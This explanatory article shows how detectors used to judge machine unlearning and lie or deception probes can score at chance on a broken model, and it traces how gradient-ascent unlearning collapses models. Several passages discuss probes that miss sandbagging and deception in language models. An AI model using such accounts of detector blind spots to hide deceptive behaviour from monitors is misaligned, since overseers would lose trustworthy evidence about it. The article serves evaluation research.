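# Broken models that pass chance-level detector tests

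## What does it mean for a detector to be at chance, and why count that as success?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Nobody can tell by reading a neural network's weights whether this has worked, so researchers usually run a detector, which is a classifier, attack, probe or statistical test meant to tell two groups apart using the model's outputs or internal states. If the detector does no better than guessing, they often count the unlearning as a success. Auditors who look for deception in language models, or who compare a modified model with a clean one, can reason in the same way. But a detector can also do no better than guessing because the model is broken, meaning that it has lost its general ability and outputs noise or the same text for every input.

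*Delete and Retain* (2025) reports a typical use of the criterion. An unlearning method removes one topic from a trained classifier that sorts documents by topic. The document collections used in the experiments include 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts from old internet discussion groups. An attack then uses the classifier's outputs to predict which posts on the removed topic were in the training data. The attack scored about 0.69 before the removal and 0.51 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the retained topics, its score fell only from 0.66 to 0.62. This suggests that the classifier no longer carries traces of having been trained on the deleted posts, though how strongly depends on what the score measures.

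### How to score a detector

Positives are the cases that a detector should flag, and negatives are the rest. In the newsgroup example, a positive is a post from the training data. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate), so both groups count equally whatever their sizes. A detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Flagging nothing also gives 0.5, and flagging by coin toss gives 0.5 on average, so 0.5 is called the chance level.

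Most detectors produce a number, and somebody has to choose the cut-off that turns it into a yes or no. A very simple attack uses only the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an example. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on, so the attack takes a low loss as a sign that the example is a member, meaning that it was in the training set. Suppose four members have losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and four unseen examples have losses 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8.

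| Flag as a member if the loss is below | True positive rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The losses are the same in every row, but the attack looks anything from useless to good depending on the cut-off. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative, with ties counting as half. Here there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one training example and one unseen example, and the rule ranks a pair correctly when the training example has the lower loss. The training examples with losses 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are each below all four unseen examples, which gives 12 correct pairs. The one with loss 1.0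 is below 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 but above 0.8, which gives 3 more. The rule ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, so the AUC is about 0.94.

Suppose that unlearning raises the four training losses to 0.9, 1.0, 1.5 and 1.7 and leaves the unseen ones alone. The rule gets 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 pairs right, and the AUC is 0.5. If the training losses rise further, to 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0, the rule gets no pairs right and the AUC is 0. An AUC of 0 doesn't protect privacy, because an attacker who flips the rule to "higher loss means member" gets every pair right. For this reason, *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) and *Less is More* (2026) both use the attacker advantage, |AUC − 0.5|, which measures the distance from chance in either direction. In the example, it is 0.44 before unlearning, 0 after the moderate change and 0.5 after the extreme one.

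Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case over-unlearning in *MUSE*, a benchmark for removing Harry Potter books and BBC news articles from language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed it in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, where they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model on data that included 100 random strings and then tried to unlearn the strings. Their attack was weakest after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, the strings' losses had become so large that they stood out, and the attack worked as well as it had before any unlearning.

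Balanced accuracy and AUC can disagree about whether a detector is at chance. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on language models they had trained to hide something. One detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 but a median AUC of 0.75. They had set its cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary instruction-following text. On these models, most answers, honest or not, presumably fell on the same side of that cut-off, although the lies still tended to score higher. Someone who saw only the balanced accuracy would conclude that the detector was at chance.

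Even with an AUC near 0.5, an attack can identify some training examples with certainty. If it identifies 2% of them this way and guesses about the other 98%, its AUC is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, the same as in the newsgroup experiment. AUC is an average, so even a high one is a poor guide to performance on particular examples. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a detector for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. With the cut-off set for a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

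Luck can also move the AUC far from 0.5 when the sample is small. Four training and four unseen examples can be arranged in order of loss in 70 ways, and two of those give 15 or more wins out of 16, so luck alone produces an AUC of 0.94 or better about 3% of the time. With 200 examples in each group, luck moves the AUC more than 0.06 away from 0.5 only about one time in twenty.

### Unlearning, membership inference and probes

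Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, which a model may already have trained on. The training data to be removed is the forget set, and the training data whose effect should stay is the retain set. One certain way to remove the forget set's effect is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard against which researchers judge cheaper methods, but retraining is usually too expensive for large models. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4.

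In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write that a method should find the output distribution *p* that minimises *D*(*p*, *p*\*) among those it can reach. Here *p*\* is the retrained model's output distribution and *D* is a measure of distance between distributions. They infer from this that the unlearned model should reveal as little as possible about the forget set and keep all its other knowledge.

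A membership inference attack is a detector that guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. Hayes and colleagues describe its use in unlearning as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns the forget set and flips a fair coin. Depending on the coin, the attacker receives either an example from the forget set or a fresh example from the same source. The attacker also receives the unlearned model and has to say which kind of example it was given. Some attackers use a fixed rule on the loss, as in the worked example. Others train their own "shadow" models on data they have chosen, to learn how a model's outputs on examples it was trained on differ from its outputs on new ones.

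An activation probe is instead a simple classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the long list of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how to build one for deception. The model receives the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. One such statement begins "The blue whale is the...". Researchers train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. They leave the statement's last five tokens (word fragments) out of the training data so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. They then apply the probe to other responses, some honest and some deceptive, and compute its AUC.

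### Two groups of data on one model

In unlearning, the usual criterion is that an attack cannot separate the forget set from data the model has never seen. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, call an AUC near 0.5 a common indication that a model has forgotten a record, and *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) links such values to the indistinguishability that unlearning aims for. If training on the forget set has left no trace, an attack should not be able to distinguish those examples from others from the same source.

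Evaluators like this attack partly because they can run it without knowing the correct outputs of a model that never saw the forget set. If the forget set is one patient's medical records, the only way to get those outputs for a diagnostic model is to train one without the records. The attack needs only the two sets of examples and a note of which is which. It also has a known target score, because guessing scores 0.5 for any model and any data, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike. Accuracy on the forget set has no obvious right value. Zero may be too low, since a model that never saw a document may still answer some questions about it from general knowledge. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) also point out in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that the attack directly measures privacy leakage, which is what many people asking for deletion care about.

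The results can look impressive. Hayes and colleagues had image classifiers unlearn 200 training pictures at a time. A standard attack was right more than 78% of the time before unlearning, and less than 55% of the time after unlearning with the two best methods.

### Honest and deceptive responses on one model

For deception, the criterion is that a probe cannot separate a model's deceptive responses from its honest ones. Evaluators hope to establish that the model isn't deceiving anyone, or at least has no internal state that accompanies deception. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" that lie detectors will one day support claims of the form "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability, whether or not the model is honest. A test in which the detector flags no lie would be part of the evidence for such a claim.

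A trained probe can run on responses even when nobody knows the correct answer, which is a large part of its appeal. But computing its AUC requires responses with reliable labels, and these are hard to get. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that others had trained to conceal things and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model isn't lying, a lie detector should score at chance on its responses, and that score doesn't show how well the detector would do on real lies.

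Natarajan and colleagues give an example of a probe scoring near chance when deception is known to be present. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, a probe with the standard pair of instructions had an AUC of 0.518 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. The second score is further from chance, but an auditor could use it only by knowing in advance to reverse the probe's scores. Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so in nearly all of them the activations did differ between honest and deceptive responses. The standard probe had missed the difference. An evaluator who knows that the model is deceptive would therefore count an AUC of about 0.5 as a failure of the probe, while one who doesn't know would count it in the model's favour.

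### The model and a reference model

A test can also hold the data fixed and vary the model. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) separates tests of different datasets on a single model from tests of one dataset across different models. In unlearning, the obvious comparison is with the retrained model. The detector is given outputs and must classify them as coming from the unlearned model or the retrained one. Hayes and colleagues note that if the two have identical distributions, even the best possible attack can do no better than chance.

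The desired property is broader here. The unlearned model should behave like a reference model that never trained on the forget set, and in principle this covers everything the model does, including the abilities it should keep. How much a test covers in practice depends on which inputs and outputs the detector receives. The main advantage is that the reference replaces a list of correct outputs. The target is again built in, as zero difference from the reference. Evaluators can compare the two models by computing an attack's score on both, as Lee and colleagues do, or by using a formal statistical test. The drawback is that someone has to train the reference.

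### Necessary but not sufficient

If a model has forgotten, an attack on it should be at chance, and if it has no internal sign of deception, a probe for that sign should be at chance, but the converses don't follow. Even these implications hold only when the groups being compared match in every other respect. Gulati and Wunder retrained small language models without the forget set, so the models had nothing to forget, and then ran an attack on them. On BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts, the AUC for one retrained model was 0.122, far from the chance value of 0.5. The benchmark's "unseen" texts apparently came from a different population than its "seen" ones. When Gulati and Wunder swapped in unseen texts from the same pool for one of their models, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

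Tu and colleagues prove that the mismatch cancels if the evaluator averages over every way of dividing the data. A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the unseen set, so swapping the two labels leaves the model unchanged but turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4, and the two average to 0.5. On a single split, though, even perfect forgetting can produce an AUC above or below 0.5.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that a failed attack does not imply forgetting, because unlearned examples resemble neither training data nor unseen data, and an attack that has learned to separate only those two will misclassify them. In the worked example, with the cut-off at 1.1, the attack classifies all the over-unlearned examples with losses from 2.2 to 3.0 as unseen, although no unseen example has a loss near theirs. The attack may also be weak. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the standard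 attack on their image classifiers with one tailored to each example, the advantage over guessing was two to three times as large on the same unlearned models.

A model that has forgotten what it was meant to forget scores 0.5, given matched data. A model that has forgotten nothing can also score 0.5 if the attack is weak enough, and so can a model so damaged that its outputs no longer depend on its inputs. The score does not measure whether the model keeps all its other knowledge, which is the second requirement in Ren and colleagues' survey.

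## Why does a broken model put a detector at chance?

If a model's output has the same distribution for both groups, no calculation on that output can recover which group an example came from. This is true whether the model is broken or has really forgotten.

To state it exactly, let *Z* be the group label (1 for a member, 0 for an unseen example) and let *Y* be whatever the detector receives from the model. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z*) measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *Z*. It is zero exactly when *Y* and *Z* are statistically independent. A detector applies some function *T* to *Y*, possibly with random steps of its own, and the data processing inequality limits what it can achieve:

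*I*(*T*(*Y*); *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

Processing can lose information about the label but can't add any, so if the model's output carries none, the detector's guess carries none either, however elaborate the attack. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, pair this data processing inequality with a cap on accuracy. When the two groups are equally common, their formula implies that a detector can be right at most about 56% of the time if the output carries 0.01 bits of information about the label, and at most 50% if it carries none.

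A detector performs at chance when its scores for members and unseen examples have the same distribution. Tulsiani (2025) proves in the lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory* that a classifier's true and false positive rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. When it is 0, the two rates are equal at every cut-off, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5. The AUC is also 0.5, because a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen example as often as it scores lower, and ties count half.

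### Constant outputs and noise

A model that gives the same output for every input meets the independence condition exactly, as does one whose output is noise generated without regard to the input. An untrained network with random weights also meets it, although its outputs vary with the input. So does the retrained model, which is useful. The condition concerns only the link between output and group label and doesn't require the output to be useful, so a detector at chance can't distinguish a retrained model from a random number generator.

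The eight examples from the previous section had losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 for the members and 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 for the unseen ones. If unlearning damages the model so badly that it gives each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, every example has the same loss. The loss per token is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, which is now ln 50,000, or about 10.8. All 16 pairs of a member and an unseen example tie, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 8/16 = 0.5. If the losses were pure noise instead, all 70 ways of ordering members and unseen examples by loss would be equally likely. The AUC would then be 0.5 on average, though it could be far from 0.5 in a sample this small.

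The members' losses are now much higher than the 2.2 to 3.0 that gave an AUC of 0 in the earlier example of over-unlearning, but they no longer stand out, because the unseen examples' losses have risen just as far. This attack can therefore detect damage confined to the forget set, but not damage that spreads evenly to everything.

A model with uniform outputs can even score closer to chance than a model that never saw the data. Gulati and Wunder's retrained model, for example, was far from chance on the mismatched book excerpts in BookMIA. An attack based only on the loss per token would give the uniform model exactly 0.5 on the same excerpts, since every text has the same loss. Attacks that also use the text itself, for instance by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, could still detect the mismatch. If the two groups of texts match, though, the text carries no information about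 membership, and these attacks also return to chance.

Real damage is rarely this uniform, but a detector's maximum accuracy falls gradually as the model's output carries less information, so a nearly constant output leaves the detector near chance. *Less is More* includes an example. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains the model to do badly on the forget set, left two language models with a utility score of 0.000. The smaller model's answers about the forget set were blank or nonsense. Yet on both models, the attacker advantage for gradient ascent was among the lowest of the seven methods compared.

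The result also depends on which of the model's outputs the detector receives. If a model prints blank text for every prompt, a detector that reads only the text can't tell members from unseen examples. The model's token probabilities and activations may still differ between the two groups. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so if one layer loses the information about which group an example belongs to, later layers can't recover it. A probe on an early layer may therefore succeed even when the model's final output is useless.

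### Information that cancels in the average

The output can depend on the group label even when the AUC is 0.5. Suppose unlearning raises two members' losses to 3.0 and leaves the other two at 0.2 and 0.4, with the unseen examples unchanged. The two low-loss members each rank below all four unseen examples, which gives 8 correct pairs, and the members at 3.0 give none. The AUC is again 8/16 = 0.5, but the rule "below 0.6 or above 2" flags every member and no unseen example.

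With only eight examples, an attacker could find a rule like that after the fact for almost any set of losses. But if the same pattern held across thousands of examples, with half the members' losses far below the range of unseen examples and half far above it, the rule would work on new examples too. The total variation distance between the two groups would be 1, the maximum, compared with 0 for the uniform model. The AUC is the same in both cases because it averages over pairs, and in the split pattern the pairs the attack gets right offset those it gets wrong.

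Measuring the AUC's distance from 0.5 in either direction doesn't help when half of the members lie on each side of the unseen examples, because reversing the attack's rule also gives 0.5. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses this measure because two of the unlearning methods in its tests had AUCs of 0.39 and 0.40. An attacker gains by reversing the rule when the members as a whole lie on the wrong side. Changing the score does work here. The unseen losses average 1.3, and if the attack ranks examples by how far their loss is from 1.3, the members score 0.9, 1.1, 1.7 and 1.7 while the unseen examples score 0.5 or less, so the AUC is 1.

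A more flexible detector, or one fitted to each example separately, can therefore recover information that has cancelled. An evaluator who responds to a score of 0.5 by trying stronger attacks may expose a model that has kept traces of the forget set. But a completely broken model will pass every attack, because its outputs contain no information for a detector to recover.

Deviations from chance can also cancel out when someone averages AUCs over several attacks or training runs. For example, AUCs of 0.39 and 0.61 average to 0.5, although each is 0.11 from chance. Taking each AUC's distance from 0.5 before averaging avoids this.

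### A training run that passes through 0.5

Suppose that over-unlearning takes an attack's AUC from 0.9 to 0.1. If the AUC changed continuously, then by the intermediate value theorem it was exactly 0.5 at some point in between. On a finite sample the AUC moves in steps and could skip 0.5, but with thousands of examples the steps are usually tiny. A run that stops at that point passes the test even if the model is broken.

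The eight examples show what the crossing can look like. In this table, unlearning multiplies the members' losses by a growing factor and leaves the unseen examples' losses at 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8.

| Factor | Members' losses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.0, 4.0, 6.0, 10.0 | 0 |

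At a factor of 2.5, the members' losses are centred roughly where the unseen examples' losses are, but are more spread out. The rule "below 0.7 or above 2.2" flags two of the four members and none of the unseen examples, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75. So the crossing here is another case of cancellation, and a single AUC can't show whether a run has settled at 0.5 or is passing through it. The PaLM 2 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, where the attack weakened and then recovered, looks like a run of this kind.

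This matters most when a developer uses the attack to decide when to stop training. If they save the model at regular intervals and keep the version with the AUC closest to 0.5, they will tend to select the point where the AUC crosses 0.5 on its way down. If training continues and the damage spreads to all text, the losses of both groups may end up at the same high value, and the AUC would return to 0.5 from below. The same run would then pass the test twice, once in the middle of over-unlearning and once after the model has collapsed.

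### The parallel in differential privacy

Researchers in differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing the people in the data, met this problem in a cleaner form. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. Take a randomised procedure *M* that answers a question about a dataset, and two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's row. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

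Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε means better privacy, and the best possible value is 0. Since e^0 = 1, every answer must then be equally likely on any two datasets that differ in one row. You can turn any dataset into any other of the same size by changing one row at a time, so the distribution of answers must be the same for all of them. Clark, Garfinkel and claffy write in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* that the answers can then have no relationship to the data. A program that always prints 0.5 has perfect privacy, and so does one that prints a random number.

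*Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* points out that constant functions are the only deterministic functions that a differentially private procedure can compute. Any other function would give different answers on some pair of neighbouring datasets, so one answer would have probability 1 on the first dataset and 0 on its neighbour, which no finite ε permits. Useful private procedures therefore must add randomness.

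Clark and colleagues describe an example where 100 firms each report the fraction of their systems that have the latest security patch. A trusted curator publishes the average with random noise added. One firm can change the average by at most 0.01. With ε = 1, the published figure is within about 0.03 of the true average 95% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the noise is a hundred times larger, so the 95% range extends about 3 in either direction, even though the true average must be between 0 and 1. Vadhan notes that the definition stops being useful when ε is below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rows, and here 1/*n* is 0.01.

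A privacy parameter means little without an accuracy figure, so researchers report the two together. Vadhan's theorem about this way of adding noise has two parts, a privacy guarantee and a bound on the error. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, goes further by defining an analysis as privacy-preserving only if it reveals useful information about the population.

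The parallel with unlearning is imperfect, because ε is a proved bound that holds against every attacker, whereas a chance-level AUC measures the result of only one attack. Still, even a proof of perfect privacy doesn't rule out a useless output, so a failed attack doesn't either.

Xu and Strohmer apply the same pairing to unlearning. Their definition limits the mutual information between the output and the group label, and also limits how far the model's loss on retained data may exceed the best achievable loss. They include the loss limit to exclude what they call "unlearn-by-collapse" solutions, such as a model with a constant output. They prove that a model meeting both limits has outputs close to those of the retrained model, if the retrained model also predicts the retained data well and behaves similarly on retained data and on the original mixture.

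Their bound on the total variation distance between the two models' outputs shows why independence alone is not enough. One term depends on the mutual information and is zero for a constant output. Another term is √(δ/2), where δ is the unlearned model's excess loss. If the best possible loss on the retained text is 1.0, the uniform model's loss of 10.8 is an excess of 9.8, which makes the term about 2.2. Since total variation distance cannot exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about this model.

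### Detectors that compare two models

The independence argument applies when the detector compares two groups of examples on one model. But if the positives are outputs of the broken model and the negatives are outputs of a healthy one, the output depends on the group. A retrained model would have losses of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 on all eight examples, as it would on any unseen text from the same source, while the uniform model has a loss of 10.8, so any cut-off between 2 and 10 separates the two models perfectly.

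In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) define unlearning through this kind of comparison. An adversary receives the unlearned model and a retrained one in random order and has to say which is which. Replacing the model with a randomly initialised one would be a trivial way to pass, and they exclude it by requiring the original and retrained models to be about equally useful. They then note that any difference in usefulness between the unlearned and retrained models would let the adversary tell them apart. Together, these points imply that a randomly initialised model passes only if the retrained model is useless too. They describe one way this can happen, in which differential privacy makes the two models indistinguishable but is strong enough to reduce both to the usefulness of an untrained network.

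Using a second model isn't enough, because the detector can still compare groups of examples. Tiwary and colleagues score each example by the gap between the original model's log-probability and the unlearned model's. For the uniform model, that gap is 10.8 minus the original loss. The gap would separate the four members from the four unseen examples with an AUC of 0.94, but all of that information comes from the original model. Tiwary and colleagues use the gap to separate the forget set from the retain set, and the original model trained on both. If the original model fits both sets equally well, the AUC for a uniform model would be near 0.5.

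According to *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, most unlearning research measures the difference between an attack's accuracy on the unlearned model and on the retrained model. This comparison has the same weakness, because each accuracy comes from comparing groups of examples on a single model. On matched data, both accuracies are about 0.5, so the difference is about zero for a completely broken model, just as it is for a perfect one.

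## How does training produce models that are broken in this way?

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training changes a model's weights in small steps that lower its loss on the training examples. Gradient ascent takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set, in the hope of undoing the original learning. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*, gradient ascent minimises

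*L*(GA) = average over the forget set of log π(*y*|*x*)

As an answer's probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so this objective has no minimum. A retrained model would have moderate losses on the forget set, about 0.8 to 1.8 in the running example, but the objective doesn't stop training there, or even at the uniform model's loss of 10.8.

### Why gradient ascent runs away

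Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a simple classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization* to show how fast this happens. In ordinary training, an example's effect on the weights for its correct class is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that class, so the effect fades as the model learns the example. Gradient ascent uses the same factor with the opposite sign. The factor approaches 1 as *p* approaches 0, so the steps stay large long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model's raw scores can move by a constant amount at every step.

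*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes the same gradient as (1/*p*) × ∇*p*. The factor 1/*p* is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001, so gradient ascent puts the most weight on tokens that the model has already forgotten. The two accounts are compatible because, in a classifier like Zhang and colleagues', ∇*p* shrinks along with *p*, and dividing by *p* cancels the shrinkage.

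The damage spreads because the same weights produce the model's answers to everything else. Wang and colleagues measured this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them, called the forget set. At each step, Wang and colleagues took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of the model's loss on a set of data. A negative value means that the step makes the model worse on that data. When they removed 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, the value fell to about −350,000 on the forget set and followed a curve of similar size and shape on the other data. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60.

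Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In their TOFU runs, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it began producing gibberish. Its similarity to a retrained model improved briefly, then dropped. When they removed 1% of the authors, the similarity peaked at the sixth gradient step. Developers can try to stop training near the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak occurs.

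### Adding a term for the retain set

Two common variants try to protect the rest of the model. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

*L*(GD) = −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

The other variant, KL regularisation, adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' predictions on the retain set. This divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

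Both retain terms are at least zero, but the total objective can still fall without limit as long as the forget loss rises faster than the retain term. The retain term also has little effect at first. The KL term starts at exactly zero with zero gradient because the model hasn't changed yet, and a model that has memorised the retain set has little loss there to reduce. The retain term begins to counteract the damage only after gradient ascent has done some, and only on the examples in the retain set. How long the model lasts before it breaks depends on the balance between the forget and retain terms, the step size and the number of steps.

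Gradient ascent with KL regularisation on 1% of the authors lowered the utility score of Wang and colleagues' Llama-2-7B model from 0.63 to 0.54. On 5% or 10%, the score fell to 0.0000, as did the smaller Phi-1.5 model's in both cases. When asked how to tell if a mushroom is edible, another model unlearned this way repeated the word "here" over and over, in a reply reproduced in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025).

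### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to slow the collapse. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected half. Let *r* = π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability of the forget answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The loss is

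*L*(NPO) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive constant. The logarithm can't go below zero, so unlike gradient ascent, this loss has a floor. Its gradient is the gradient ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight:

*W* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

At the start, *r* is 1, so *W* is 1 and the two methods take the same step. As the answer becomes less likely, *W* shrinks towards zero.

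| Answer's probability relative to the original (*r*) | Weight in gradient ascent | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 |

A smaller β makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the two gradients converge as β goes to zero. The last row is less extreme than it looks because π is the probability of the whole answer, so *r* falls to 10⁻¹⁰ if each of ten tokens becomes ten times less likely.

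Zhang and colleagues also prove a result about how fast the two methods diverge in logistic regression, a simple model with two possible outputs. They assume that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples barely overlap. The model's raw scores on the forget set then move away from their starting values by a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps *t* under gradient ascent, but only like log *t* under NPO. Training ten times as long under NPO eventually adds only a roughly fixed amount to that distance, so NPO still diverges, but much more slowly. The theorem covers only the forget set and puts no limit on the harm to other data in a large language model.

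Experiments with NPO are encouraging but mixed. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed their statistical comparison with a retrained model while keeping most of the model's utility. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 10%, Llama-2-7B's utility fell from 0.63 to 0.51 after NPO with KL regularisation, and to 0.00 after gradient ascent. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* also describes a model trained with NPO and a retain term that kept repeating "1. P" when asked about the best way to catch a butterfly.

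### The LUME training curves

In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) tracked all four objectives over ten epochs, or passes over the data, and measured forgetting, attack success and general ability after each epoch. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on short stories, invented biographies with fake personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They split each kind of document into a forget set and a retain set of similar size. To measure forgetting, they had the model complete passages and answer questions about them. Their attack used the model's loss to separate real biographies in the forget set from similar biographies that the fine-tuned model hadn't seen. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

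Before unlearning, the model reproduced both sets perfectly and the attack had an AUC of 1. The curves then went as follows.

| Objective | Scores on the forget and retain sets | Attack AUC | Drop in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Both fall to 0 | Falls to 0.5, the fastest of the four | Largest |
| KL regularisation | Both fall sharply around epoch 5 | Falls to 0.5 | Second largest |
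| Gradient difference | Both fall to 0, then the retain scores rise | Falls to 0.5, then goes below it after epoch 7 | Third largest |
| NPO | Both fall more slowly towards 0 | Still high after epoch 10 | Smallest |

Ramakrishna and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.5 as the desired level, but they also print three sample answers from the end of training, and in all three the models trained with gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL regularisation replied with a row of question marks. One of the questions asked for an invented person's social security number. A model that had never seen the number would probably have made one up or declined to answer. A model they trained on the retain set alone answered none of the forget-set questions correctly, but it scored 0.2 for completing the passages because it wrote sensible continuations that shared some words with the originals. The zeros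 for gradient ascent are therefore too low to indicate clean forgetting.

Gradient difference probably did worse on the attack test than gradient ascent alone, falling below 0.5, because its retain term partly repaired the model. Gradient ascent alone damages the model's predictions on every biography, so the forget set and the unseen biographies end up with similar losses. The retain term trains the model to predict biographies again, which should lower its loss on the unseen ones while the forget term keeps its loss on the forget set high.

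The NPO model had the opposite problem. It replied with an empty string to two of the three sample questions, but when asked to identify a painter from a real biography, it still correctly named Karl Sterrer. This fits with the attack still succeeding, since the attack used the real biographies.

MMLU questions have four options, so the chance level is 0.25, and the scores that Ramakrishna and colleagues plot lie roughly between 0.25 and 0.5. A fall of a few points is therefore a larger share of the model's measurable knowledge than it would be on a scale that started at zero.

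The timing also varied by model. With the same settings, Qwen 2.5 7B declined more slowly and reached zero on both forgetting measures by epoch 7 of gradient ascent, while a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model forgot almost nothing in ten epochs. A number of epochs that is safe for one model may therefore break another.

### RMU and the 25% target

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of raising its loss. It minimises

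*L*(RMU) = average over forget texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's activation vector for text *x* at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*x*) is the original model's vector, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and α are constants. The first term moves activations on forget texts towards one arbitrary point, and the second keeps activations on retain texts near their original values. Both terms are squared distances, so the loss can't go below zero, and moving activations on forget texts past the target increases the first term.

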